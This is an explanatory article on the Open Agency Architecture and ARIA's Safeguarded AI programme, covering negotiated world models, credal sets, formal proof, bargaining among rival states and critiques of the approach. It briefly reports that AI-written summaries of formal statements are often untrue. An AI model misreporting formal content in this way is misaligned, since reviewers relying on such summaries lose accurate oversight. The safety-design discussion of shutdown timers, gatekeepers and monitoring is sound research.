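# Jointly negotiated world models and specifications in the Open Agency Architecture

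## What does the Open Agency Architecture ask the parties to agree on?

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a plan for building a very capable AI system that many parties would direct together. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, published it in December 2022. The parties would first write a world model, an explicit mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves. They would then use the language of that model to state their demands, meaning what they want to happen and what they refuse to risk. Developers would train AI systems against the model and the demands, software would prove how far each system meets the demands, and a bargaining procedure would select one system. A stakeholder is anyone with a say in the model, the demands or the bargaining, whether a company, a citizens' assembly or a state. Rival states are the hardest case because they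 have the least reason to trust one another's claims about what a system will do.

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad aims for an AI system that would end the "acute risk period" without creating risks worse than those of the status quo. This period is roughly the years in which a badly built or misused AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. He calls the system a stop-gap, which would hold off disaster while people work out more ambitious ways of aligning AI with human values.

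### Policies, training and proof

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an explanation of the plan that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie define a policy as a function that takes the sequence of actions and observations so far and returns a probability distribution over possible next actions. For an electricity grid controller, the observations might be demand and the load on each line, and the actions might be orders to power stations.

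In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The policy is usually a neural network, a very large array of numbers that people cannot easily read. When the trials take place inside a model of the world, the method is called model-based. Dalrymple's example is MuZero, a game-playing system that plans using a model it has learned. Unlike MuZero's model, OAA's must make sense to human readers.

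Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. The proof covers every case allowed by the model of the system, not only the cases somebody thought to test. Model checking is an automated form that establishes that a system satisfies a specification relative to a given model. Formal verification already works on some real software. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of OAA's successor programme, cites a project of the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. It adds that the effort needed for proofs has scaled poorly with the size of the system.

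Dalrymple wants proof because he thinks that the usual safety checks give weak assurance. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, discusses two of them. An evaluation puts a finite set of questions to an AI model and estimates how often the answers are unsafe. A bad result reveals a real problem, but a clean result says little about prompts outside the set, or about users who build the AI model into larger programs. Red-teaming asks skilled people to provoke the worst output they can, and they cannot try everything. He would prefer a guarantee of this form:

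for every C in I, P(the trajectory is unsafe, given C) ≤ p

Here C is a possible starting condition of the environment in which the system will operate, I is the set of all starting conditions that count as plausible, which may be infinite, and p is the tolerated probability. A trajectory is a complete history of the model as a sequence of states and actions. The words "for every" make the statement cover all the conditions in I, which no finite set of questions can do.

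People can write down, argue over and amend the terms of this guarantee: which conditions belong in I, how the world moves from one state to the next, which histories count as unsafe, and how large p may be. OAA mainly asks the parties to settle these four terms and a rule for choosing among the policies that meet the guarantee.

An opaque network gives the parties nothing comparable to negotiate over. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler writes that advanced AI is commonly pictured as a single agent whose plans are internal, possibly uninterpretable and in effect secret. Drexler and Dalrymple are both writing about safety, but this opacity would also be a problem for diplomacy. Two governments could each test such a network for a year, and each would have its own sample of the network's behaviour but nothing that they could jointly amend.

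### The plan in order

davidad separates three activities that end-to-end training runs together: describing the world and the stakeholders' wishes, planning against that description, and acting. Broken into components, the sequence runs as follows.

1. An agenda-setting system helps the stakeholders' representatives agree which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation at all. In Kolly and Segerie's account it also ranks which physical phenomenon to model next and which moral demand to formalise next.
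2. Modellers, which are AI services, draft purely descriptive models from data and human ideas, and people review the drafts much as programmers review code. Some modellers search for histories that the current model permits but that would greatly surprise an expert, since these often point to a mistake.
3. Elicitors, also AI services, help each stakeholder to write desiderata. A desideratum is one thing that a stakeholder wants to happen or not to happen, written as a function of the model's possible histories. Some elicitors look for histories that satisfy every desideratum so far and that people would nonetheless hate.
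4. Version-control systems, comparable to the software with which programmers track changes to shared code, record each edit to the model and to the desiderata. They also log which stakeholders have reviewed an edit, where they defer to one another and where they disagree. A change to the model can force a revision of the desiderata that depend on it.
5. Reinforcement learning inside the model produces policies that do well under various weightings of the desiderata. A verified simulator feeds the training with pessimistic runs, in which the current policy goes wrong in ways that the model allows.
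6. Model checking establishes limits on how badly each policy can do relative to the model and the safety demands. Capable AI systems may guide the search for a proof, but they can affect only its cost and never its correctness.
7. A bargaining solver calculates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one party and at least as good for all the others.
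8. A review process gives the stakeholders reports on the selected policy and on where the world is heading without it. They then decide whether to deploy it, by weighted majority vote or by some other rule that a weighted majority prefers.
9. The chosen policy goes into operation for a limited time. It works at a high level of abstraction and hands detailed tasks to narrow policies with much shorter lives.

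Kolly and Segerie place another step between the solver and deployment, in which people probe the chosen network with ordinary safety techniques such as red-teaming and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network). Dalrymple thinks this may be unnecessary if the model checking works, but he expects at least one stakeholder to insist on it.

The sixth step matters most to parties who distrust one another. In the 2024 version of the plan, the search for a proof produces a proof certificate, a record that lets a small, simple program confirm the result without repeating the search. A stakeholder does not have to trust the AI that trained the policy or the AI that found the proof, as long as it trusts that program and the world model and specification it helped to write.

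This arrangement also explains the name. According to Kolly and Segerie, the result would resemble an international organisation, an "agency", more than a unified "agent", and it would stay open to inspection by its many contributors. Drexler notes that his architecture describes roles, and that the same powerful AI model could fill any or all of them. His scheme relies for safety on visible plans, bounded tasks and independent checks rather than on keeping each part weak.

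### Four hypotheses

Dalrymple rests the plan on four hypotheses, and he presents them as plausible bets.

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, which concerns the world model, holds that developers can train a purely predictive model that covers the critical dynamics accurately enough to end the acute risk period, and that a group of humans can fully understand it, as people understand existing science. The model would express deep uncertainty with credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions used where nobody can defend a single one. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple expects the work to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A reader of their explanation objected that even a model of one computer might need to include every undiscovered security flaw in it, unless formally verified hardware and software replaced the ordinary kind. The estimate seems defensible only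 if a cautious model can flag unfamiliar behaviour as possibly dangerous without knowing the particular flaw, as the same reader suggested might be possible.

The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is about the demands ("deontic" means concerned with what is permitted or forbidden). It claims that there is a set of human-intelligible features of finite histories such that humanity has a high probability of surviving if all of them stay near zero, and that available technology can keep them there. Dalrymple's analogy is that a person who knows nothing about music can still protect everyone's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. If this is right, the parties would need to agree on a list of clear limits, but not on the rest of ethics. Kolly and Segerie accept this for a period of weeks but doubt it for decades, because the deployed policy would have great influence and an incomplete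 list would have more time to fail.

The technical part of the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is that it will become possible to train policies for which a verified checker can establish high-confidence bounds. The political part is that this will happen early enough that switching to the plan would be a strong improvement for every member of a coalition large enough to carry it out. In support of the technical part, Kolly and Segerie note that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. But they concede that model checking of policies trained by reinforcement learning worked only in simple environments at the time, and that they did not know whether it would scale within a few years.

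Dalrymple is most confident of the Time-Bounded Optimisation Thesis, the claim that designers can put a time limit on reinforcement learning so that even a high-performing agent avoids locking in its results. One method is to make the reward turn negative after a deadline unless the agent has entered a shutdown state. Kolly and Segerie quote a description of this as a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button, which a person could press at will.

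It is less clear how long the timer should run. In the 2022 post, davidad suggests that the founding coalition might give the top-level policy "some number of decades". Four months later, Kolly and Segerie give a week as an example for the high-level policy and a minute for the narrow ones. A week and several decades are very different commitments for rival states, because a state that dislikes the result of a one-week deployment can refuse the next one, whereas a deployment of decades would bind them more like a constitution.

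Dalrymple adds that if any hypothesis fails, it should fail visibly before deployment and produce "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is easy to accept for model checking, where no proof would mean no deployment, but harder for deontic sufficiency. A checker can correctly prove that a policy satisfies a list of demands that omits something vital, and then only the elicitors' search for bad cases and the human reviewers' judgement could stop the policy from being deployed.

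### When the parties bargain, and what they must share

In OAA, the desiderata come before training because the training reward is derived from them. Some negotiation, over the agenda, also happens early, but the parties need not settle the conflicts among their desiderata at that stage. Training produces a range of policies under different weightings, and only then does the solver calculate how much each party would value each policy and compute the numerical bargain. A short summary of OAA can therefore be only half right if it suggests that the parties negotiate their values first and somebody then trains an AI on the outcome. Kolly and Segerie come close to suggesting this when they write that the model would be trained on desiderata settled through negotiation.

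Under this order, two countries with a common grid could compare candidate controllers, each with a proven limit on blackouts and an expected cost, and bargain over those instead of deciding in the abstract how many hours of blackout equal a given rise in price. The drawback is that developers must train and check many policies where one might have been enough. The parties must also agree at the start on which weightings to try, because the solver can choose only from the policies developers have trained. In 2024, Dalrymple was less specific about timing and asked for bargaining solutions that could "facilitate" training for several objectives at once, which leaves room for the bargain to shape the training as well as follow it.

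The parties do not have to believe the same things, although the phrase "shared world model" can suggest otherwise. A model built on credal sets is a large class of models and can include more than one scientific theory of the same phenomenon. The version-control system records where stakeholders "agree to disagree". In a note on governance that Kolly and Segerie reproduce, Dalrymple goes further, writing that OAA would elicit separate goals and "even differing world-models" from the stakeholders before bargaining over policies.

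The parties need a common language. Dalrymple makes this explicit in the 2024 thesis, asking for a general framework in which people can write many different models and connect them, rather than a fixed list of the kinds of thing that exist. At a minimum, the parties therefore seem to need to share the modelling language, the meaning of its statements and the program that checks proofs. They do not have to agree on every fact, but each remaining disagreement makes it harder to find a policy acceptable to everyone.

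### Who sits at the table

The plan gives little detail about who the parties would be. davidad refers to human representatives, stakeholders and a "founding coalition" that would set the time limit, but he does not say who belongs to the coalition. The 2023 governance note mentions companies and countries. In it, davidad argues that a joint programme modelled on the International Space Station would come more naturally to OAA than to plans that tune a single artefact, because different AI laboratories have strengths suited to different components. He associates the single-artefact plans with the Manhattan Project.

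Kolly and Segerie raise the open questions of whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, ethnicities, companies or generations, including people not yet born, and how anyone would represent them, weight them and measure their gains and losses. Dalrymple concedes that anyone who proposes to impose OAA must also say something substantive about who gets high bargaining power, and he offers citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as examples.

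The plan uses the weights in at least two places, the solver and the review vote, and does not require the two sets to match. A state could do well in the bargain and still lose the vote on deployment. Under a plain weighted majority, the coalition could also deploy a policy the state had voted against. The founding documents mention no veto, though a rival power would presumably ask for one first.

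### From the 2022 post to the 2026 programme

The name and many of the high-level ideas came from Eric Drexler, then at Oxford. He argued for dividing consequential tasks among proposers, critics and implementers whose plans remain visible. LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page dates Dalrymple's post to 20 December 2022 and Kolly and Segerie's explanation to 19 April 2023. The explanation included a fast roadmap in which laboratories would make formal commitments in late 2024 or 2025, or by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium would be building OAA by 2029.

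Dalrymple then took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research, where he directed a £59m programme called Safeguarded AI. He published the programme's first thesis in February 2024. A month later he added a note to the 2022 post calling it largely outdated, and he stopped using OAA as a proper name. He still regarded Safeguarded AI as an open agency architecture in the general sense.

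The thesis kept the chain of model, specification, training and proof but reduced its scale. Dalrymple aimed for a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing a power grid or planning clinical trials, instead of a model adequate for ending the acute risk period. A "gatekeeper" built with frontier AI would let a system operate only after a proof that the system met the agreed specification. One strand of the work, the "sociotechnical gate", covered collective deliberation over acceptable risks, bargaining solutions and the decision whether to deploy.

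The largest change came in November 2025. ARIA had invited bids, due by 1 October, for an £18m grant to one entity that would host the programme's entire machine-learning agenda. Dalrymple explained why the agency stopped the selection in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, he now thought many of the necessary capabilities would arrive without special funding, and he had judged it more likely than not that no bidder would succeed. The programme would instead broaden its tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

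Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, took over as director in 2026 after Dalrymple's almost three years in the post (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026). Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann confirms that the £18m was moved from machine learning to tooling. She also judges timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less likely than before, and redirects the programme towards making society more resilient. Research on eliciting preferences and on quantitative bargaining continues in a strand on sociotechnical integration. The training of certifiable policies, which would supply the options for such a bargain, no longer has its own technical area.

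The programme runs to the end of 2027, and cybersecurity is now its first area of application. ARIA opened a call for that work in May 2026 with a deadline of 1 July, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The call is now rolling, with the next cut-off on 31 October 2026 and £2.5m to £3.5m available for each "Blue Team", according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice.

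## What would the shared world model contain, and how would many people write it?

The world model in OAA has a simple mathematical form, however large its contents grow. In Kolly and Segerie's account, it consists of two functions, an observation function and a transition rule. Both act on a state, which describes the modelled part of the world at one moment. For an electricity grid, the state might list the output of each power station, the load on each line, the weather and the condition of every transformer. The observation function turns the state into what the controller can measure, which is only part of the state. For example, a sensor may measure the load on a line but not detect a crack in its insulator. The transition rule takes the current state and the controller's action and returns the possible next states.

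In OAA, the transition rule returns a credal set, which is a range of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution an ordinary simulator uses, because some of the probabilities are unknown. Kolly and Segerie give the example of market prices. A standard financial formula covers ordinary movements, but nobody can defensibly estimate the probability of a crash unlike any before it, and a model that omits the crash in effect gives it a probability of zero. davidad notes that mathematicians have reinvented credal sets several times, under names such as "imprecise probability" and "robust Bayes". He calls the model "infra-Bayesian", a term from the work of Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, which here means reasoning with credal sets and judging each policy by its worst case within the set.

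### How the worst case decides

Suppose that the stakeholders will accept at most a 3% risk of a major blackout over one winter, and that they have two policies to choose from. The main unknown is q, the probability that a pipeline supplying several gas power stations fails. The pipeline is new, so engineers can defend only the claim that q lies between 0 and 10%. Policy A relies heavily on gas, while policy B pays to keep other stations in reserve. In the model, their risks are:

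risk under A = 0.5% + 35% × q

risk under B = 1% + 10% × q

| Probability of pipeline failure (q) | Blackout risk under A | Blackout risk under B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.85% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 2.25% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 4% | 2% |

Across the credal set, A's risk lies between 0.5% and 4% and B's between 1% and 2%. The worst case decides, so A fails and B passes. A would be the safer choice if q were below 2%, and an analyst who settled on a single estimate of 5% would have found both policies acceptable. In symbols, a policy passes if

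max over P in K of P(blackout) ≤ 3%

where K is the credal set and P is one distribution in it.

The credal sets in davidad's plan are convex, which means that any weighted mixture of two distributions in a set is also in that set. The mixture's blackout risk is the weighted average of the two distributions' risks, so it cannot exceed the higher of them. A checker therefore needs to examine only the extreme points, which here are q = 0 and q = 10%.

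This rule is cautious, and its caution can grow with the number of theories and the length of the forecast. Adding a distribution to the set can never lower the worst case, so a rival theory can shorten the list of policies that pass but never lengthen it. The transition rule also returns a credal set at every step, and the worst case may take the bad end of the range each time. If the daily chance of a pipeline failure is anywhere between 0 and 1%, the worst case over 30 days is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Modellers could tighten this bound by describing what links one day to the next, such as the rate at which the pipe corrodes, but this would make the model larger.

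In a comment on davidad's post, the AI alignment researcher Nate Soares described the resulting gamble, which is that the set of models can be wide enough to include one in which the harm from any dangerous plan becomes visible, yet narrow enough that some useful policy still passes. Soares thought that the plan depended heavily on this balance and that, if it was achievable, a toy example should be able to show how. He reported that davidad agreed and already meant to produce one.

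Kolly and Segerie proposed a version of the video game Super Mario that uses credal sets instead of ordinary probabilities. In a later review of their explanation, one of the two wrote that nothing like it had appeared after two years. He called the lack of prototypes his main reason for not recommending more "safe by design" research to policymakers. This criticism seems fair, since a small example wouldn't need a powerful AI system or an international coalition.

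### Many scales and many kinds of mathematics

A model that had to track every molecule would be useless. Kolly and Segerie write that simulating even a single room from the molecular level up is infeasible. In their example, if a robot in a room is conducting a chemistry experiment, the model must include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion, but otherwise it can usually leave out the microscopic level. The narrow policies would train in simulators that run only a small part of the model, at higher resolution.

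A coarse description can be dangerous if it hides something that the detailed one would reveal. The standard protection is an idea from computer science that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls a sound abstraction. Suppose somebody runs the detailed model for one step and then simplifies the result. The abstraction is sound if simplifying first and then running the coarse model for one step always allows every result they could have reached that way.

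In the grid example, the detailed model might track the temperature inside each transformer, while the coarse model records only whether the transformer works. If a transformer can overheat and fail within an hour in the detailed model, the coarse one must allow a working transformer to fail within an hour, with a range of probabilities that includes the detailed model's figure. An upper limit on blackout risk proved in the coarse model then also holds in the detailed one. The coarse model may allow failures that could never happen, which makes it more cautious but not unsafe.

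Models must also connect across subjects. Dalrymple's examples are a lockdown, which changes the pattern of demand on a power grid, and a vaccine programme, which changes the course of an epidemic. Epidemiologists and grid engineers use different mathematics. The 2024 thesis lists dozens of formalisms that the programme aims to unify, including differential equations (which describe smooth change), Markov processes (in which the next state depends only on the present one) and Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving between places).

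This variety is one reason the programme wants a common language for models rather than one fixed list of the things in the world, or ontology. Dalrymple argues against building in a fixed ontology. He quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which holds that the outside world is endlessly complex and that designers should build in only methods for finding and capturing that complexity. Dalrymple wants a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people can write many ontologies. The theory of ordinary differential equations is a familiar example, since people can use it to describe how quantities change, whether they are studying planets or prices.

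Ammann compares the ambition with the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis for the database language SQL and its many products. Database designers can use SQL without accepting anyone else's list of what exists. The programme's mathematical basis is category theory, which studies how structures fit together, because circuits, Petri nets and graphs are all collections of objects related by rules. A common language would also let rival states begin modelling a shared river or grid before agreeing on how to classify everything connected with it.

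### From a proposed change to an accepted one

Suppose the grid model treats all transformers alike, and an engineer wants it to account for their age. The engineer asks an AI modeller for a draft. Dalrymple's list of tasks for such systems includes extracting physical quantities from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts, finding mathematical models in scientific papers, and proposing corrections to inconsistent data. The modeller returns a patch, a proposed change to the existing model along with the reasons for it.

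The patch must be small enough for one expert in the relevant field to understand fully. Kolly and Segerie describe a system in which people build a complex model from many such patches, so nobody has to understand the whole model. The expert on transformers needs to know what the new part assumes about the weather, but not how the meteorologists justified those assumptions.

Software would then check the form of the patch. In Ammann's design, the database can reject a change that comes without a proof, and it checks only what the change affects. These checks can catch contradictions and ill-formed statements, but they cannot establish that transformers age as the patch assumes.

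That judgement belongs to the human reviewers, who would question the change, ask for revisions, and approve or reject it. davidad argues that this kind of review can work at a very large scale because Google already does it for its code, which he says runs to several billion lines, each reviewed by at least three people. But programmers can also test new code by running it, whereas nobody can black out a country to test a model of blackouts. davidad also warns that reading an AI system's summary of a formal statement cannot replace understanding the statement, because the summaries are often untrue.

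The version-control system would log each approval, each deferral to another party's judgement, and each unresolved disagreement. A country with few transformer specialists might accept the judgement of another country's engineers, and where two parties could not agree, the credal set could cover both positions. Later readers could then see which statements every party had examined and which ones most parties had taken on trust.

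Many teams would edit the model at once, and their edits would sometimes conflict. Ordinary version control compares lines of text, so it can miss edits that contradict each other in meaning. For example, one team might limit a power line to 400 megawatts while another adds a plant that sends 500 megawatts through it. Because the two edits are in different files, version control would merge them without reporting a conflict, even though the resulting grid would be impossible. Ammann wants the system to merge structured mathematical objects instead of text, and to report which constraint a conflict violates. It would also keep abandoned branches, so people could see which alternatives a team had tried.

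A change to the model can also mean that stakeholders' demands have to be rewritten. Davidad calls this "rebasing" the demands, borrowing programmers' term for reapplying changes made to an old version of some code to a newer one. Suppose that the first version of the grid model records only whether a region has a blackout, and that a stakeholder has demanded a blackout risk of no more than 3%. A patch then replaces this yes-or-no variable with the number of hours that each district spends without power. The demand now refers to a variable that no longer exists, so somebody has to decide whether "blackout" will mean one district without power for an hour or the whole region without power for a day.

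Software could find every demand that a patch affects and suggest a translation of each, but the choice between translations can change what a party has secured. A rival might even propose an accurate refinement of the model because the obvious translation would weaken another party's demand. It would therefore be sensible to require the party that made a demand to approve its translated version, even if other experts had approved the patch.

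### Six levels of world model

A party's ability to review the model depends on how it was built. Dalrymple and colleagues rate the possible approaches from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The last column of the table is an inference from their definitions.

| Level | What serves as the world model | What an outside expert could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | The data and the code |
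| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by asking whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models | The test results and sample models |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Every part of the model |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Every part, and the proof |
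| 5 | Nothing; the system must meet its specification in every possible world | The specification |

OAA's requirement that a group of humans fully understand the model is closest to Level 3. The 2024 thesis aimed for Levels 2 to 4. One system can mix levels, for example by modelling its sensors rigorously and social behaviour less rigorously.

Level 1 is the easiest to reach, because developers can train a simulator on data without writing down any theory. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that such a model is safe. Errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions, and they can persist when the system updates itself. A Level 1 model would also give two governments that distrust each other nothing they could amend. Level 3 looks like the lowest level at which they could negotiate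 the model's contents.

Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers, and scientists do so for epidemics and particle physics. For larger systems, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write probabilistic programs, which describe uncertain processes in code that people can read and correct. They expect that making these programs predict accurately will be one of the main difficulties. The other main route is to learn a distribution over theories from data by Bayesian inference, the standard method of updating probabilities on evidence. The exact calculation is usually too large for any computer, so developers would have to approximate it.

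### What AI systems can write today

In May 2023, when language models were much weaker, Turan, Collins and colleagues published *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*. Their minimal world model was a council of experts who would write down what they expected each policy to do, using simulations where these existed. Language models would later turn the experts' statements into formal ones. To train them, developers would have a language model describe correct formal models in plain English, then use the pairs in reverse to teach the system to produce each formal model from its description. According to the later review of Kolly and Segerie's explanation, language models could already more or less do this translation and would probably improve without special effort.

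Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports that judgement, at least for code and proofs. Ammann cites MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help. Estimates of how long a human engineer would need ranged from two to 17 weeks. For mathematics, she cites a 2025 *Nature* paper by Hubert and colleagues on olympiad-level formal reasoning, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, another system trained to write formal proofs.

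These results are better evidence of how much AI systems can write than of whether they could describe the world correctly. A rebuilt program can be compared with the original, and a proof checker rejects a faulty proof automatically. But a false model of a transformer can be well formed, and no program can detect the error without good data about transformers. AI modellers may therefore produce patches far faster than experts can judge them. Ammann similarly expects that, as proof becomes automatic, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which are the parts people most need to audit carefully.

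ARIA's programme is building tools for this work. In its call for the infrastructure and interaction projects, ARIA asked for version control, automatic checking of models and proofs, and AI assistants to help people write and review world models. By May 2026 it had committed all the money for tooling. The theory projects are working on the common modelling language, the infrastructure projects on a database in which many AI agents can work in parallel, and the interaction projects on ways to show reviewers hidden assumptions and odd cases.

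People can already build formal models together in CatColab, from the Topos Institute, and AlgebraicJulia brings category theory to scientific programming. Ammann's thesis describes what the programme's tools should do but gives no measurements of how well they do it. The most informative trial would be a small one in which two teams with different views model the same grid and someone counts the errors their reviewers miss.

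### Is an adequate model feasible?

The oldest objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Kolly and Segerie concede that a sufficiently precise model might need a large share of all human knowledge, much of it not yet in a form that a computer can use. They reply that the model can omit whatever a cautious policy will leave alone. For example, it does not need a finished theory of particle physics, because the checker would reject any policy that might interfere with experiments at CERN, the European physics laboratory. They would model quantum chemistry and everything above it, but they do not know how much of the biosphere and human civilisation this would have to include.

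Dalrymple and colleagues make three further replies. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which they illustrate with a formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and an ε of one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 98% for a week and practically zero for 20 years. A bound near zero doesn't mean the policy would fail, but a model would have to be much more accurate to give the same assurance for the deployment of several decades that davidad once suggested as it gives for a week.

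Their second reply is that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous system would need an accurate model but not one that people could read, and OAA depends on people reading its model.

davidad's answer to this difficulty is that developers can throw away whatever they have learned that does not fit into human understanding. He thinks this likely to work for world models though not for policies, and he uses the game of Go to show the difference. Its rules are simple, but the best policies for playing it are beyond anyone's understanding. Power grids and epidemics have no such compact rules, so the example shows that the separation is possible without showing that it is available where OAA needs it.

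Every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model for negotiation, but the model may still be too inaccurate to prove anything useful.

*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a safe system needs models of the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one, and that developers should build them with symbolic methods or ordinary software engineering, not neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They would instead list possible behaviours for each person and require the policy to be safe for every behaviour listed.

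This should work well for electricity demand. A modeller can state that a household will use between zero and 10 kilowatts without a theory of why. Persuasion is much harder to model. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, a reader asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, a description that covers everything people might do. If the model allows that people may do anything after talking to an AI system, no policy that involves talking to them will pass. The method therefore seems better suited to a system that controls a grid than to one that advises a government.

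The computation required may be as serious a problem as the knowledge required, since developers must train policies inside the model and then check them against it. In 2023 Kolly and Segerie knew of no simulation, at any scale, that used credal sets in this way. Turan and colleagues add that some checking software accepts only a finite number of states, so modellers have to divide continuous quantities into steps. With ten steps for each of 20 quantities, the model has 10²⁰ states. Early experiments in which a program learned where to place the divisions gave promising results, but only with few quantities. The main hope is to divide the model into parts that software can check separately, which again requires sound abstractions.

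These doubts bear on Dalrymple's claim that the whole model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, which cost several billion dollars. A rough calculation suggests that human review would fit within that budget. If three reviewers each spent half an hour on every patch, a million patches would take about 850 person-years, or about $170m at $200,000 a year. The total would still be manageable if several states each insisted on their own reviewers. But a million patches is only a guess, and the calculation leaves out computing and the collection of new data. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explanation found the comparison with the collider very implausible, and doubted that the method could produce even a robot factory with a proof of safety.

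Software flaws could add far more work if the model had to list every one. A cautious modeller can instead state that an unverified computer behaves as documented on ordinary inputs and may do anything on unusual ones. Any policy that sends unusual inputs then fails in the worst case, so the modeller doesn't need to know which flaw it would have exploited.

This addresses the worry that an AI system will attack computers, but not the worry that a human enemy will. If the model allows outsiders to send strange inputs to the grid's control room, the worst case is a successful attack under any policy. Every policy would then fail unless the stakeholders replaced the vulnerable equipment or counted only the harm that a policy adds.

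Replacing the equipment would itself be a very large project. Dalrymple and colleagues list rebuilding old software in verified form as one use of their approach. They also report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs about the software did not cover. One proposed remedy is to extend verification down to sensors, memory and processors. This would strengthen the guarantee but make the comparison with the collider harder to defend.

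*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* identifies Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as the two most substantive critiques of the approach. Dickson writes that its supporters believe proofs can in effect guarantee a failure rate of zero for complex software in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which allows specifications to include probabilities of harm and does not depend on a failure rate of zero. He is right about the paper, and the 3% limit in the blackout example is a guarantee of this kind. Whether anyone can prove a limit low enough to be useful for a complex system is a separate question.

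A commenter on the same post denied that anyone could, and called the claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible "risible". The commenter added that monitoring a running system would be pointless if its makers had a guarantee. That is mistaken because the guarantee holds only relative to the model. Dalrymple wants monitoring to detect when the real environment departs from the modelled one, and the parties would then know that their proof no longer applied. The first objection will stand until somebody produces a convincing example. Another commenter accepted much of the criticism but thought that AI systems could still help to secure ordinary software, where the thing to be modelled is itself a formal object.

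## What happens when the parties disagree about the facts?

Two states can study the same evidence with the same modelling tools and still reach different conclusions. Suppose states X and Y share the power grid from the earlier example and keep its 3% limit on the winter's blackout risk. For a proposed controller, X's engineers put the risk between 1% and 2%, while Y's put it between 4% and 6%. They have exchanged data and gone through each other's reasoning, but neither side has changed its estimate.

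OAA's founding documents are compatible with two ways of handling factual disagreements. The parties could pool their theories in one wider model and require a policy to meet the limit under all of them. Or each party could keep its own model, and the bargaining solver would use that party's beliefs to estimate how much each policy is worth to that party.

Most of the 2022 post points towards pooling. In it, davidad makes the formal world model the only source of information for the program that trains the central policy. In the comments, he agrees that people should start with much simpler worlds, in which forecasters would model how actions lead to outcomes and a broader group of stakeholders would decide what each outcome is worth to them. His 2023 governance note refers to "differing world-models", which fits separate models better. He doesn't specify in either place whose beliefs the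 solver should use to calculate what a policy is worth to a stakeholder.

X and Y can record many disagreements without resolving them. If a policy meets the limit under both sides' theories, they can deploy it. Disagreement becomes a problem when the choice of policy depends on who is right.

### Pooling the theories

Pooling puts both sides' probability distributions into one credal set. In the example, the pooled risk runs from 1% to 6%. This range includes the values between 2% and 4%, which neither side believes, because the set must contain every mixture of its members. The worst case is 6%, so the checker rejects the controller even though X believes it is safe.

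Pooling is attractive because nobody has to decide which theory is more likely. X and Y would not have to negotiate over a statement such as "X's engineers are 60% likely to be right", which neither government could easily defend at home.

The drawback is that there may be no acceptable policy left. Suppose that X trusts a gas pipeline but doubts an undersea power cable, while Y has the opposite view.

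| Policy | Blackout risk under X's theory | Blackout risk under Y's theory | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the pipeline | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Rely on the cable | 4% | 1% | 4% |

Each state would accept one of the two policies, but both policies fail the pooled test. OAA lets the solver choose a lottery over policies, and here a fair coin toss between the two would pass, because its risk is 2.5% under either theory. But once the coin lands, one state believes it faces a 4% risk and would have good reason to vote against deployment. If the risks in the table were 2% and 5%, the coin toss would also fail, because its risk would be 3.5%.

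If the parties reject every policy, the old controller stays in place, even if both sides think it worse than either alternative. They could avoid this by limiting how much a policy may add to the existing risk. davidad suggests something similar for an initial period after deployment, when the safety features would measure only the difference that the system's own actions make.

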